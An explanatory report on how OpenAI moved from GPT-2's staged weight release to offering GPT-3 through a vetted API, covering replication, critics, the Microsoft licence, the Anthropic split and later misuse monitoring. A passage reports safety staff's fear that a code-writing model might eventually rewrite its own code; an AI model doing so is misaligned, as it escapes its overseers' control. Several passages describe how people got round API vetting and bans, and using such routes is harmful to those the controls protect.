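# OpenAI's 2020 decision to release GPT-3 through an API, and what it took from GPT-2

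## What had OpenAI learned from releasing GPT-2?

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering its language model GPT-3 to approved customers through an application programming interface (API). Customers could send text to the model and receive text back, but the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, for anyone to download. It had held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it worried about misuse, and that experience shaped how it released GPT-3.

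A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that might come next in a passage. To make it write, software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model is a network of simple units, and each connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one affects the other. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve the predictions. The largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them.

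In practice, a model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and the right hardware can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. They don't need the developer's permission for either, and the developer can't see what they do. An open-weight release (OpenAI usually says "open-sourcing") puts the file online for anyone to download, and the developer can't delete the copies people have made. Terms of use don't help much. OpenAI asked people to use GPT-2 "responsibly", but one of its policy staff conceded that licences are not practically enforceable around the world. The staff member was interviewed for Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community.

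### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. (It first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million.) It withheld the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code, citing the risk of malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that some researchers could rebuild the model themselves. It argued that withholding the weights would at least limit who did so first and give everyone else time for discussion.

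OpenAI was motivated by both alarm and tactics. A senior employee told Shevlane about sitting in an airport generating fake news on Brexit and realising how good the model had become. In January the same employee had read a Google blog post that listed long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar system. The employee assumed Google would publish in the usual way, so OpenAI had to move first if it wanted to frame the discussion.

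OpenAI did not use the phrase "staged release" until May. It means publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with time between stages to study the effects. MIT Technology Review called this a revised stance, which seems fair, since the February post had promised only further discussion in six months. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model at the same time. It judged the model's misuse risk higher than the smallest model's but well below the largest's, and thought many groups could already train something comparable.

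The 774-million-parameter model followed in August. By then OpenAI had seen little misuse and many benign applications, such as code completion and grammar correction. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) cites both, along with what OpenAI had learned from outside partners. OpenAI released the model even though some of its own evidence weighed against release. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

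In November OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It argued that this model seemed only slightly more convincing than the one already public, that releasing it would help people building detectors, and that there was still no strong evidence of misuse. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that developers of future models would have one complete example of a staged release. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

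### What the studies found

The claim that the largest model was only slightly more convincing comes from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A script removed stray advertisements and similar text, and no one hand-picked the best stories. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

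| Model | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The first step up is clear. The second is not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it to become so with more respondents, and the biggest model's best stories did score higher. All of these results rest on a single news item. Comparing the 1.5-billion model with the 774-million one is the right way to estimate the extra harm from publishing the larger model, since the smaller one was already out. But a developer who always compares the next model with the last one published can justify a long series of releases, each a small step beyond the last.

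The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism was worried about fine-tuning. Its researchers assembled four collections of texts (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. They prompted every copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last sentence of each answer back in as the next prompt, and collected about 50 outputs per model. Counts of distinctive words and automatic sorting by topic both suggested that the models had picked up their sources' vocabulary and positions. The outputs mostly stayed consistent with the intended ideology, though the white supremacist model at one point attacked Christianity, apparently because one of its source manifestos had set out that view in order to refute it. The researchers had not yet tested whether the text would persuade or recruit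 readers.

Researchers tested Grover, a system that other academics had built to write and detect fake news. It became much worse at recognising GPT-2's text once GPT-2 had been fine-tuned. It still caught a small share of that text and almost never flagged human writing, which could be enough to raise suspicion about an account that posts a lot.

OpenAI's best detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need roughly 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The difference matters because people write most of the text online. If a detector made mistakes equally often on human and machine writing, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human posts at 95% accuracy and 100 at 99.99%. Solaiman and colleagues also found that detection was less accurate on short passages and on text from bigger models.

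OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly just after the February publicity, but no sign that they were writing code to do it. This is decent evidence about amateurs, but weak evidence about anyone else. Solaiman and colleagues said they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals, and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard considered a foreign power the most likely culprit in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written the day after the announcement.

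### How the model got out anyway

Delaying a model's release works only if nobody else publishes an equivalent. Replicating a model from published methods takes code, data and computing power. OpenAI's paper described GPT-2's method, the data came from the open web, and the computing was affordable. Howard guessed that a month's training would cost about $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. Shevlane puts the cost at $25,000 to $50,000.

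Grover came first, in late May, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The team followed OpenAI in keeping its largest model off the public web, but it published the training code and sent the weights to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, vetted these researchers by searching for their names on Google.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a copy of the largest GPT-2 model and a plan to publish it. OpenAI's policy head talked to Leahy about disinformation, but Leahy was only partly persuaded. Leahy decided against publishing after a call with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the safety of advanced AI. The researcher granted that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that labs needed a norm under which a developer could take its time without being undercut.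 Leahy kept the weights private. The copy was weaker than Leahy had thought, and in an *Addendum* to the announcement Leahy admitted to "several rookie mistakes" in measuring it.

On 22 August, two graduate students at Brown University publicly released a model the size of the full GPT-2, two days after OpenAI had noted that nobody had yet done so. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the strategy of delay relied on such models being hard to replicate, and offered theirs for download. The software company Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model in September. Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor had to wait four to seven months for something close to the full GPT-2. The low end presumably counts the copies of Grover sent by email.

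All of these projects ran on Google's computers, and Google did not charge Leahy or the Brown students. One of the students told Shevlane that this was marketing, because models of this size were then much easier to train on Google's chips than on those of its rival NVIDIA, and Google wanted papers that showed this. OpenAI's schedule therefore depended on the restraint of competitors, students and a hardware vendor who had no obligation to OpenAI.

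Quite a few other developers did hold back models. Hugging Face and AI21, two language-technology companies, matched OpenAI's release schedule, and NVIDIA published the code to train an 8.3-billion-parameter model but withheld the weights. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and thinks companies found restraint easier than universities did, because managers can stop a publication. But withholding a model became less effective as retraining got cheaper. By May 2024, retraining the smallest GPT-2 cost about $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. A much larger model would remain expensive to reproduce for longer, and GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2.

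### The critics, and OpenAI's answer

Many academics thought OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, since the model was mainly an enlarged version of one it had published the year before. Howard reported this complaint but didn't fully share it, because people outside the field were amazed by what the model could do. Some people in the field were amazed too. A former OpenAI intern recalled, in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), searching a dialogue model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. Part of the trouble, according to Shevlane, is that a lab can hardly call its model dangerous without also calling it a breakthrough, and academics already felt that company labs took too much credit. The digital rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

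Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the fuller case for publishing the model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in The Gradient. Zhang argued that fake text deceives people only while they don't know it exists, much as Photoshop lost most of its power to mislead once everyone had heard of it. On this view, secrecy protects nobody and stops other scientists from checking results and building on them. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. The Photoshop comparison is weaker for spam and automated abuse, which can do damage in large volumes even when nobody believes the text. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make.

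The best-supported complaint came from researchers who could not get access to GPT-2. OpenAI named four partner institutions. Its standard agreement, as Solaiman and colleagues summarize it, required partners to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. Zellers's group asked for access, found the offer too restrictive for its research and built Grover instead. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but had not been given access. In at least these two cases, restricting access helped produce the copies that OpenAI was trying to delay.

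OpenAI answered that its main concern had always been later, more powerful models. It called the February decision an experiment and the finished release a test case for such models. The senior employee told Shevlane that if publication norms did not start to change while the idea still seemed like a joke, nobody would be ready in five years, when it would matter. The argument is reasonable but hard to test, because GPT-2 proving harmless would not count against it. People were still arguing in 2025 about whether the caution had been justified. The best evidence for the argument is that Google and Microsoft also withheld language models in early 2020. However, Shevlane could not interview the researchers on those projects, and the source for Microsoft's motive is an OpenAI employee.

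Two practical problems remained after the experiment. One was that OpenAI could choose only the date and size of each release. It worried about particular uses, such as phishing or fake news, but it could only release or withhold a whole model. Once a model was public, spammers and developers of grammar checkers had the same file, and OpenAI could not take it away from the spammers.

OpenAI also had to work out how to let outsiders study a model without giving them a copy. It started by giving some partners a "secure sampling interface" to the larger models, which let them request text without access to the weights. The Grover team was offered something similar but found that it could not change how the software picked each word, a setting that strongly affects whether a detector can spot the generated text. Researchers needed the weights for that kind of work, but Solaiman and colleagues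 acknowledged that each additional partner raised the chance of a leak or a hack.

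## What did OpenAI launch in June 2020, and why not publish the model?

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, which it called "the API". The announcement, *OpenAI API* (OpenAI, 2020), described a general-purpose tool that people could try on almost any task in English, whereas most AI systems had a single use.

Users gave the model instructions in the text they sent, called the prompt. For example, a user could write "Translate English to French", give one worked example (sea otter, *loutre de mer*) and add the word "cheese", and the model might continue with *fromage*. OpenAI also advertised further training on a customer's own examples, though Shevlane dates the general version of that feature to December 2021. This training ran on OpenAI's machines, so customers never received the resulting weights either.

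The API began as a private beta, open only to users whom OpenAI admitted. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that it was free for the first two months and that others could join a waitlist. Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* that the first testers included Reddit, the legal technology company Casetext and Latitude, which makes the text adventure game AI Dungeon. Another tester was the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts the year before.

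### Three reasons for keeping the weights

In an FAQ below the announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it around the same time. VentureBeat cited an estimate that training GPT-3 alone had cost more than $12 million. OpenAI did not explain why publishing the weights would hurt its income, but anyone who downloaded them could have sold the same service.

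OpenAI also cited the size of its models, writing that they took a lot of expertise to deploy and were very expensive to run, so few organisations except larger companies could benefit from them directly. An API would give smaller businesses access. GPT-3 was indeed hard to run. It has 175 billion parameters and needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory, while GPT-2 generally fits on a single graphics processor. Connor Leahy, who had by then moved on from copying GPT-2 to copying GPT-3, told Shevlane that the hardware to run the model would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

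This is a good reason to offer an API but a weak reason to withhold the weights, because OpenAI could have offered the API and published the weights too. Customers who couldn't run the model themselves would still have paid for the service. The API also later offered smaller models, which are cheaper to run.

The last reason, and the only one on the list that concerned the public's good, was misuse. OpenAI argued that it could not predict what people would do with its models, so it felt "inherently safer" to release them through an API and "broaden access over time". If it published a model and a harmful use then turned up, it could no longer adjust anyone's access. This argument holds even if GPT-3 wasn't dangerous, as long as OpenAI didn't know whether it was and might want to change its mind.

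OpenAI did not present the API as a continuation of GPT-2's staged release, despite the similar promise to broaden access. Staged release had ended with the full GPT-2 online for anyone to download. In 2020 OpenAI promised only to let more people use a service, and said nothing about eventually publishing the weights. It dropped the waitlist for that service in November 2021 and credited new safety features for the change, as SiliconANGLE (2021) reported.

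OpenAI discussed GPT-2 in a separate answer about what it would do about misuse, given its earlier warnings. It wrote that a key concern with GPT-2 had been malicious use, such as disinformation, which is hard to prevent once a model is open source. Through the API, it could limit who used the model and for what purposes.

### What OpenAI added after the launch

The post still carries its June date, but OpenAI revised it on 18 September 2020, and some of its most quoted passages date from after the launch. Press reports from June show that OpenAI gave all three reasons at launch. VentureBeat quoted the passage about misuse and repeated the one about funding. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* covered the size and cost of the models. Hern (2020), in *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, quoted OpenAI's explanation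 that it was starting with a private beta because it couldn't anticipate every consequence.

The answer about GPT-2 changed much more. In a copy dated 31 July, OpenAI wrote only that it would cut off harmful uses, was researching misuse with outside academics, and had so far vetted each user individually. VentureBeat's launch report mentions the research with academics, so some form of this answer probably existed in June.

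| Content of the post | Press, June 2020 | Copy of 31 July | Revision of 18 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasons for an API | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access only for approved users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Termination for harmful uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review of each application before launch | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Warning about open-ended applications | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Statement that misuse of GPT-2 was hard to prevent once public | Not reported | No | Yes |

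OpenAI may have reviewed applications before it described the process publicly, but the direct comparison with GPT-2 seems to have come later. At launch, OpenAI argued in general terms that it could not adjust access to a model after publishing it, and did not name GPT-2 in that passage.

### One application, from request to termination

Suppose a developer wants to build a tool that writes social media posts from any prompt a user types. The developer first has to get into the private beta, which could take a while. In July, *MIT Technology Review*'s article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* described OpenAI as "drip-feeding" access to selected applicants, and by September tens of thousands of people had applied. Once admitted, the developer can experiment with the model but can't yet open the tool to the public.

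The September rules require a production review for that. OpenAI asks whether it currently supports this kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application is, how the developer plans to deal with misuse, and who the end users will be. The tool does badly on most of these questions. Anyone can use it and it accepts any prompt, so nothing in its design stops someone from using it to write a hundred fake testimonials instead of a bakery's announcement.

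OpenAI was especially wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts with little effort, and this tool nearly fits that description. In Shevlane's extreme example, an application just passes its users' prompts to GPT-3 and returns the answers, so everyone who uses it has full access to the model and OpenAI's vetting of the developer achieves very little.

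The developer could come back with a narrower tool that serves only registered shop owners, writes at most 60 words about a product in the shop's catalogue, and requires a person to approve each post. OpenAI listed limits on users, length and topic, along with a human in the loop, as ways to make an application safer. The narrower tool would have stood a better chance of approval in 2020, although OpenAI didn't say how it weighed the answers. It might still have been rejected later, because by early 2022 OpenAI's guidelines ruled out applications that post content on social media.

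If OpenAI approved the tool, the developer could filter its output with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which OpenAI supplied to catch toxic language. One staff member told Shevlane that it made sense to assume developers were "well-intentioned but lazy", and so to make the safe option the convenient one. OpenAI could also ask for a test account and try to misuse the tool, or check automatically that every request began with the approved instructions. It built more classifiers to monitor the model's output, including one for political text. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, so people could read only a tiny fraction.

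Some limits protected the model more than the public. A customer could try to copy GPT-3 by distillation, training another model on its outputs. This works better if the customer can see the probability GPT-3 assigned to each alternative word. By default, the API showed only the five most likely options at each step, and it capped each customer's usage. A staff member thought that only the largest customers could collect enough output to matter.

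If shop owners used a developer's tool to write fake reviews, OpenAI could cut off the developer's access. The tool would then stop working, because the developer has no copy of the model. In July, OpenAI's stated grounds for cutting off access were uses that caused physical or mental harm, including deception, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). By September it had added applications with too few guardrails against misuse by their users, so a developer with honest intentions could lose access for building a careless product.

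### A bottleneck and a filter

Shevlane divides this approach into two parts. OpenAI first needs a bottleneck, meaning that people who want a model like GPT-3 can get one only from a lab that controls its use. It then needs a filter, the API, which lets useful applications through and stops harmful ones.

GPT-3 was harder to copy than GPT-2 because training it took about 124 times as much computing, roughly 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations against 2.5 × 10²¹. Students had been able to copy GPT-2 with free computing from Google. Copying GPT-3 meant splitting the model across many machines and keeping them all busy, which Leahy said no one could do alone. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that computing was the scarcest resource, since GPT-3's design was so close to GPT-2's.

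This can work even if other labs offer similar models, provided that they also police how people use them. But a single developer who publishes the weights of an equivalent model gives spammers a way around everyone's controls. OpenAI's staff knew this, and one of them called the lead that computing gave them "tiny" and put it at "a year, at best". OpenAI had also published a paper describing GPT-3's methods in May, before the API launched, so it was relying on the expense of reproducing the model rather than on secrecy.

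The filter let OpenAI judge each use separately, which it could not do when it released GPT-2. Limiting model size is a crude way to control use, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, good or bad. Through the API, OpenAI could accept a grammar checker and refuse a spammer. Shevlane thinks this also changed which risks OpenAI paid attention to. Its discussion of GPT-2 had centred on fake text spreading online, while its guidelines for GPT-3 also covered medical diagnosis, sorting people by protected characteristics and extracting personal information from data. GPT-2 could probably have done some of these things, but OpenAI had little reason to write rules that nobody could enforce.

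The other advantage was that OpenAI could reverse its decisions. Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people usually learn what a technology does to society only once it is too widespread to change. Each step of GPT-2's staged release was final, and OpenAI couldn't use a small model to learn about misuse that only a large one makes possible. With the API, it could offer its largest model straight away, watch what customers did and tighten the rules later. In practice it might hesitate, since banning a use it had already approved would hurt paying customers.

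GPT-3's flexibility also helped. People often had to fine-tune GPT-2 before it did anything interesting, so they wanted the weights. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a prompt alone, which gave developers less reason to ask for a copy. Shevlane warns against concluding too quickly that OpenAI designed the API to solve the problems of 2019. The strategy might have been mainly a business plan, with protection against misuse as a bonus, and many of OpenAI's decision-makers might never have thought of it as a response to those problems.

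### Lesson or business decision?

One OpenAI employee remembered the decision differently, telling Shevlane that putting models behind an API was a way of following up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2". OpenAI had already given some of its GPT-2 partners a sampling interface in 2019, which fits this account.

Another employee said the API started around January 2020 as an internal tool, because OpenAI learned more about its large models when more of its staff could play with them. Then people noticed that it "might be good enough to be like a product". The employee said OpenAI also had its agreement with Microsoft and some incentive to make money, and that earning some would help the relationship.

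The same employee said the researchers had tried to keep GPT-3 quiet. They held the paper back for months, then published what the employee called "a really big, dull paper", with plenty of graphs and no blog post to promote it. But a product needs publicity, and GPT-3 got a lot in July, when early users began sharing what it could do. The API undid the researchers' attempt to avoid attention, which would be odd if caution about GPT-2 had been the main motive for releasing the model that way.

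OpenAI's leaders were open about their commercial motive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Vanian on launch day that OpenAI probably couldn't succeed in its mission "without doing things like this along the way", and cited Walt Disney's line about making money in order to make more movies. Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) described the new pitch as an invitation to pay for a more powerful version of what OpenAI had once called too dangerous to release.

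OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman put more weight on GPT-2. In a December 2020 interview with Tech Brew, *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*, he called the decision not to open-source GPT-2 the "canonical moment" when OpenAI realised that publishing everything wasn't necessarily good. "There's no undo button for open source," he said. Brockman had a product to defend by then, but OpenAI had made much the same argument in the original June post.

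The most plausible reading is that OpenAI had an API because it wanted revenue and already had an internal tool, and that its experience with GPT-2 shaped a good part of how it ran the API. A company that only wanted revenue would have had less reason to inspect each application and turn customers away. The employee who spoke of unfinished business said that, as far as they knew, such hands-on review was rare among companies with APIs. The review isn't conclusive evidence of a motive beyond revenue, because a scandal would have been bad for business too. Keeping the weights private helped OpenAI earn revenue and control the model's use equally well, so that choice alone is very weak evidence of motive.

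### The Microsoft licence

In September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, a decision that had little to do with controlling misuse. OpenAI (2020) announced in *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its own products and services, and that API customers would notice no change. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, but OpenAI did not use that word in its announcement. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model".

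Other customers therefore had to send their prompts to OpenAI, while Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, could build the technology directly into its products. The licence is compatible with OpenAI's argument about misuse, since one large company with a contract is much easier to hold to account than everyone who might download a public model. But Microsoft's announcement was mostly about new products and its cloud business, and OpenAI offered no safety reason for the deal.

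### The departures that led to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced in *Organizational update from OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2020) that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research and a leader of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, was leaving. It said that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. They later founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. In the same announcement, OpenAI promoted Mira Murati, partly for leading the API launch.

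Shevlane reports that many onlookers thought the group had left because commercial pressure conflicted with safety, and that they pointed to the API as the prime example. Shevlane adds that the people who left had not publicly criticised OpenAI. In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei said it was false that they had left over the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation, and added, "I was involved in commercialization." Amodei said the disagreement was about how to do such things and whether people could trust the organisation doing them.

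OpenAI's staff appear to have disagreed about the API itself. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI* (2025), a book by the journalist Karen Hao, members of the safety team objected before the launch because GPT-3 was good at writing code, and they feared that such a system might eventually rewrite its own. After the launch they pressed for tighter controls, mostly without success. Hao also reports that Amodei had wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately.

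Hao's account of the split centres on Altman's conduct. Several people who left, including Amodei, complained to board members that Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the deployment of GPT-3 in advance, while letting people who disagreed believe they still had a say. In a later chapter, *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that Amodei saw such behaviour as a danger to humanity, not just ordinary corporate manoeuvring. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* recounts that the journalist Keach Hagey also found personal causes, including a struggle with Brockman over control of the language model projects.

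These accounts can be reconciled, because Amodei could accept selling access to GPT-3 and still object to the timing, the controls or the way Altman reached the decision. There is enough evidence to call the launch one of the grievances behind the split, but not to say that Anthropic's founders left simply because OpenAI had put GPT-3 behind a paid API.

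## What did control through the API prevent, and what did it cost?

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers partly so that it could see and stop misuse. In March 2022, after almost two years of running the API, eight of its staff reviewed the results in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*. They wrote that OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3.

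OpenAI had not prepared for much of the misuse. It had designed its guidelines and detection around misleading political text and around malware that people might write with Codex, its coding model. It then found people advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The review has no breakdown of how common each kind was, so it doesn't show that disinformation was rare. OpenAI could also count only the misuse it detected, and careful propaganda is harder to detect than advertisements for dubious medical products.

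At least one control, a cap on the length of GPT-3's output, did very little to prevent misuse. OpenAI set the cap because people behind earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried allowing longer texts for a small number of customers, it found that the cap had little effect on violations. It came to think that short posts could be the bigger danger, because they make misleading content look popular. OpenAI could correct this mistake because it still controlled the model, but until then the cap had also restricted honest customers.

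OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. It also said it had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project.

OpenAI was judging its own work here. It believed it had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off approach, but it published no incident statistics that would let anyone check, and said only that it was looking for ways to share statistics that year. "Hundreds of actors" could be most of the abusers or a small fraction. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, October 2023) scored ten AI developers, including OpenAI, on 100 measures of openness. None of the ten published any form of usage report. Companies that kept their weights private could see far more of what their users did, but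 on the measures that concern how people use a model they averaged 43%, against 49% for companies that published their weights.

### Two cases of misuse

The best-documented misuse that OpenAI caught was in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose maker, Latitude, was among the API's first testers. Players type an action and the model writes what happens next. In April 2021, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), a new OpenAI monitoring system revealed that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

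Latitude gives a different order of events. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, it writes that it learned players were publishing such stories and told OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to forbid them. Either way, the discovery came late. The game had used GPT-3 since July 2020, and players had complained since its early months, when it still ran on GPT-2, that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Wired also found that OpenAI had exempted Latitude from the content filters it required of most customers.

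Latitude now had to adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence, or build its own in a hurry. It built its own. The filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop", and in Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica*, one player said it had blocked a scene in which a mother hugs her children goodbye. It also automatically banned some players by mistake, including some for text the model had written. The model produced such text because there was unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used for fine-tuning and, according to Latitude, in OpenAI's underlying model.

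Latitude's staff also read players' private stories to check them, which many players considered an invasion of privacy. Latitude stopped this in August 2021. Techdirt reported that Latitude and OpenAI agreed the same month on a new approach that would produce fewer false alarms and let people keep playing when they set off OpenAI's filter.

In this case the text itself broke the rules, so software could search for violations. It still had to distinguish an 8-year-old child from an 8-year-old computer, and sentences written by the player from those written by the model.

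Liam Porr's blog showed no signs of misuse that OpenAI could look for. In the summer of 2020 Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could write posts people would take for human work. He had no access to the API, but a PhD student who did ran his prompts and sent back the results. According to Shevlane, Porr wrote a title, a short summary and the first couple of sentences of each post, then picked from five to ten continuations and barely edited them. He published about one self-help post a day. One of them, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr stopped after two weeks because he'd had enough, not because OpenAI had noticed.

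The posts contained ordinary advice and were a problem only because Porr published them without telling readers that a model had written them, which OpenAI couldn't tell from the text. Vetting each user didn't help, since the approved user was passing the output to somebody else. Another of Shevlane's interviewees pointed out that a person could pose as a researcher on fake news and run a fake news factory from the same account. Porr's experiment was fairly harmless. It shows that a beginner could do it, but a single case can't show how often such things happened.

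OpenAI responded to Porr and similar cases by explaining its rules to developers in more detail. An employee told Shevlane that the rules were hard to write. OpenAI was happy for people to show GPT-3 to friends or quote it in a research paper, but not to put it on a screen at a public talk and ask it about Muhammad. The company struggled to put that difference into a contract.

### Too much text to read

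In March 2021, GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 people to keep up. It used automatic classifiers instead. One staff member told Shevlane that technology should end up doing 95% of the work.

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose the 4.5 billion words came in 100-word pieces, or 45 million pieces a day, and one in 10,000 broke the rules. Suppose the classifier caught 90% of the bad pieces and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the good ones. (These rates are invented, since OpenAI's review gave none.) It would catch 4,050 violations, miss 450 and raise about 45,000 false alarms. About 41 people could read everything it flagged, far fewer than it would take to read all the text. But eleven out of twelve flags would be wrong, so a company that let the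 software ban people without checking would mostly ban innocent users.

People have to read private text both to check the flags and to label the examples that train the classifier. In May 2021 about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories appeared on the message board 4chan. In AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, Latitude explains that it traced them to a contractor who was labelling text for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children. OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, though nobody published it. OpenAI stopped sending samples to that supplier.

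### From the waitlist to open sign-up

As its monitoring improved, OpenAI became less strict about who could use the API, and in November 2021 it replaced the waitlist with open sign-up. By March 2022, residents of 152 countries could sign up, by Shevlane's count, but residents of China and Russia could not. Researchers and people using GPT-3 for themselves no longer needed approval.

OpenAI still required production review after this change, as of early 2022. It therefore inspected products in advance, but for everyone else it relied on noticing misuse after it had begun. OpenAI said it had become more confident that it could do this. Porr's blog is a reason for doubt, because someone who does the same thing through their own account has no product to submit for review. The same is true of people who use ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022.

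### Accounts closed and harm prevented

OpenAI began publishing regular reports in 2024 about the accounts it closed. The closures are well documented, but how much harm they prevented is much harder to establish, because that depends on what the users would have done without OpenAI's models.

The first report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), said in February 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had shut out five groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to The Decoder, the groups had used the models for tasks including debugging code, translating technical articles and writing phishing messages. The next month OpenAI (2024) cited the case in a comment to a US government agency studying open-weight models. It argued that if it had published the weights, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware and OpenAI could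 not have stopped them.

That is true, and it is the clearest example of what keeping the weights made possible. But OpenAI had also reported that its models gave such groups only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work. If so, losing access was not much of a setback. OpenAI and Microsoft may have gained more from seeing what the groups were working on than from cutting them off.

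Influence operations raise the same problem. In May 2024 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* that it had closed accounts behind several campaigns and that its services had not significantly increased their audiences. OpenAI might have caught the campaigns early, but Ben Nimmo, who investigated them for the company, gave a reason to suspect they would have failed anyway. KQED quoted him as saying that AI helped the campaigns write more and translate better, but didn't solve their main problem of getting anyone to see the results.

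People who lose an account can also go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a probably Russian operation that had come back after an earlier ban, and noted that more and more of the people OpenAI banned were using several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

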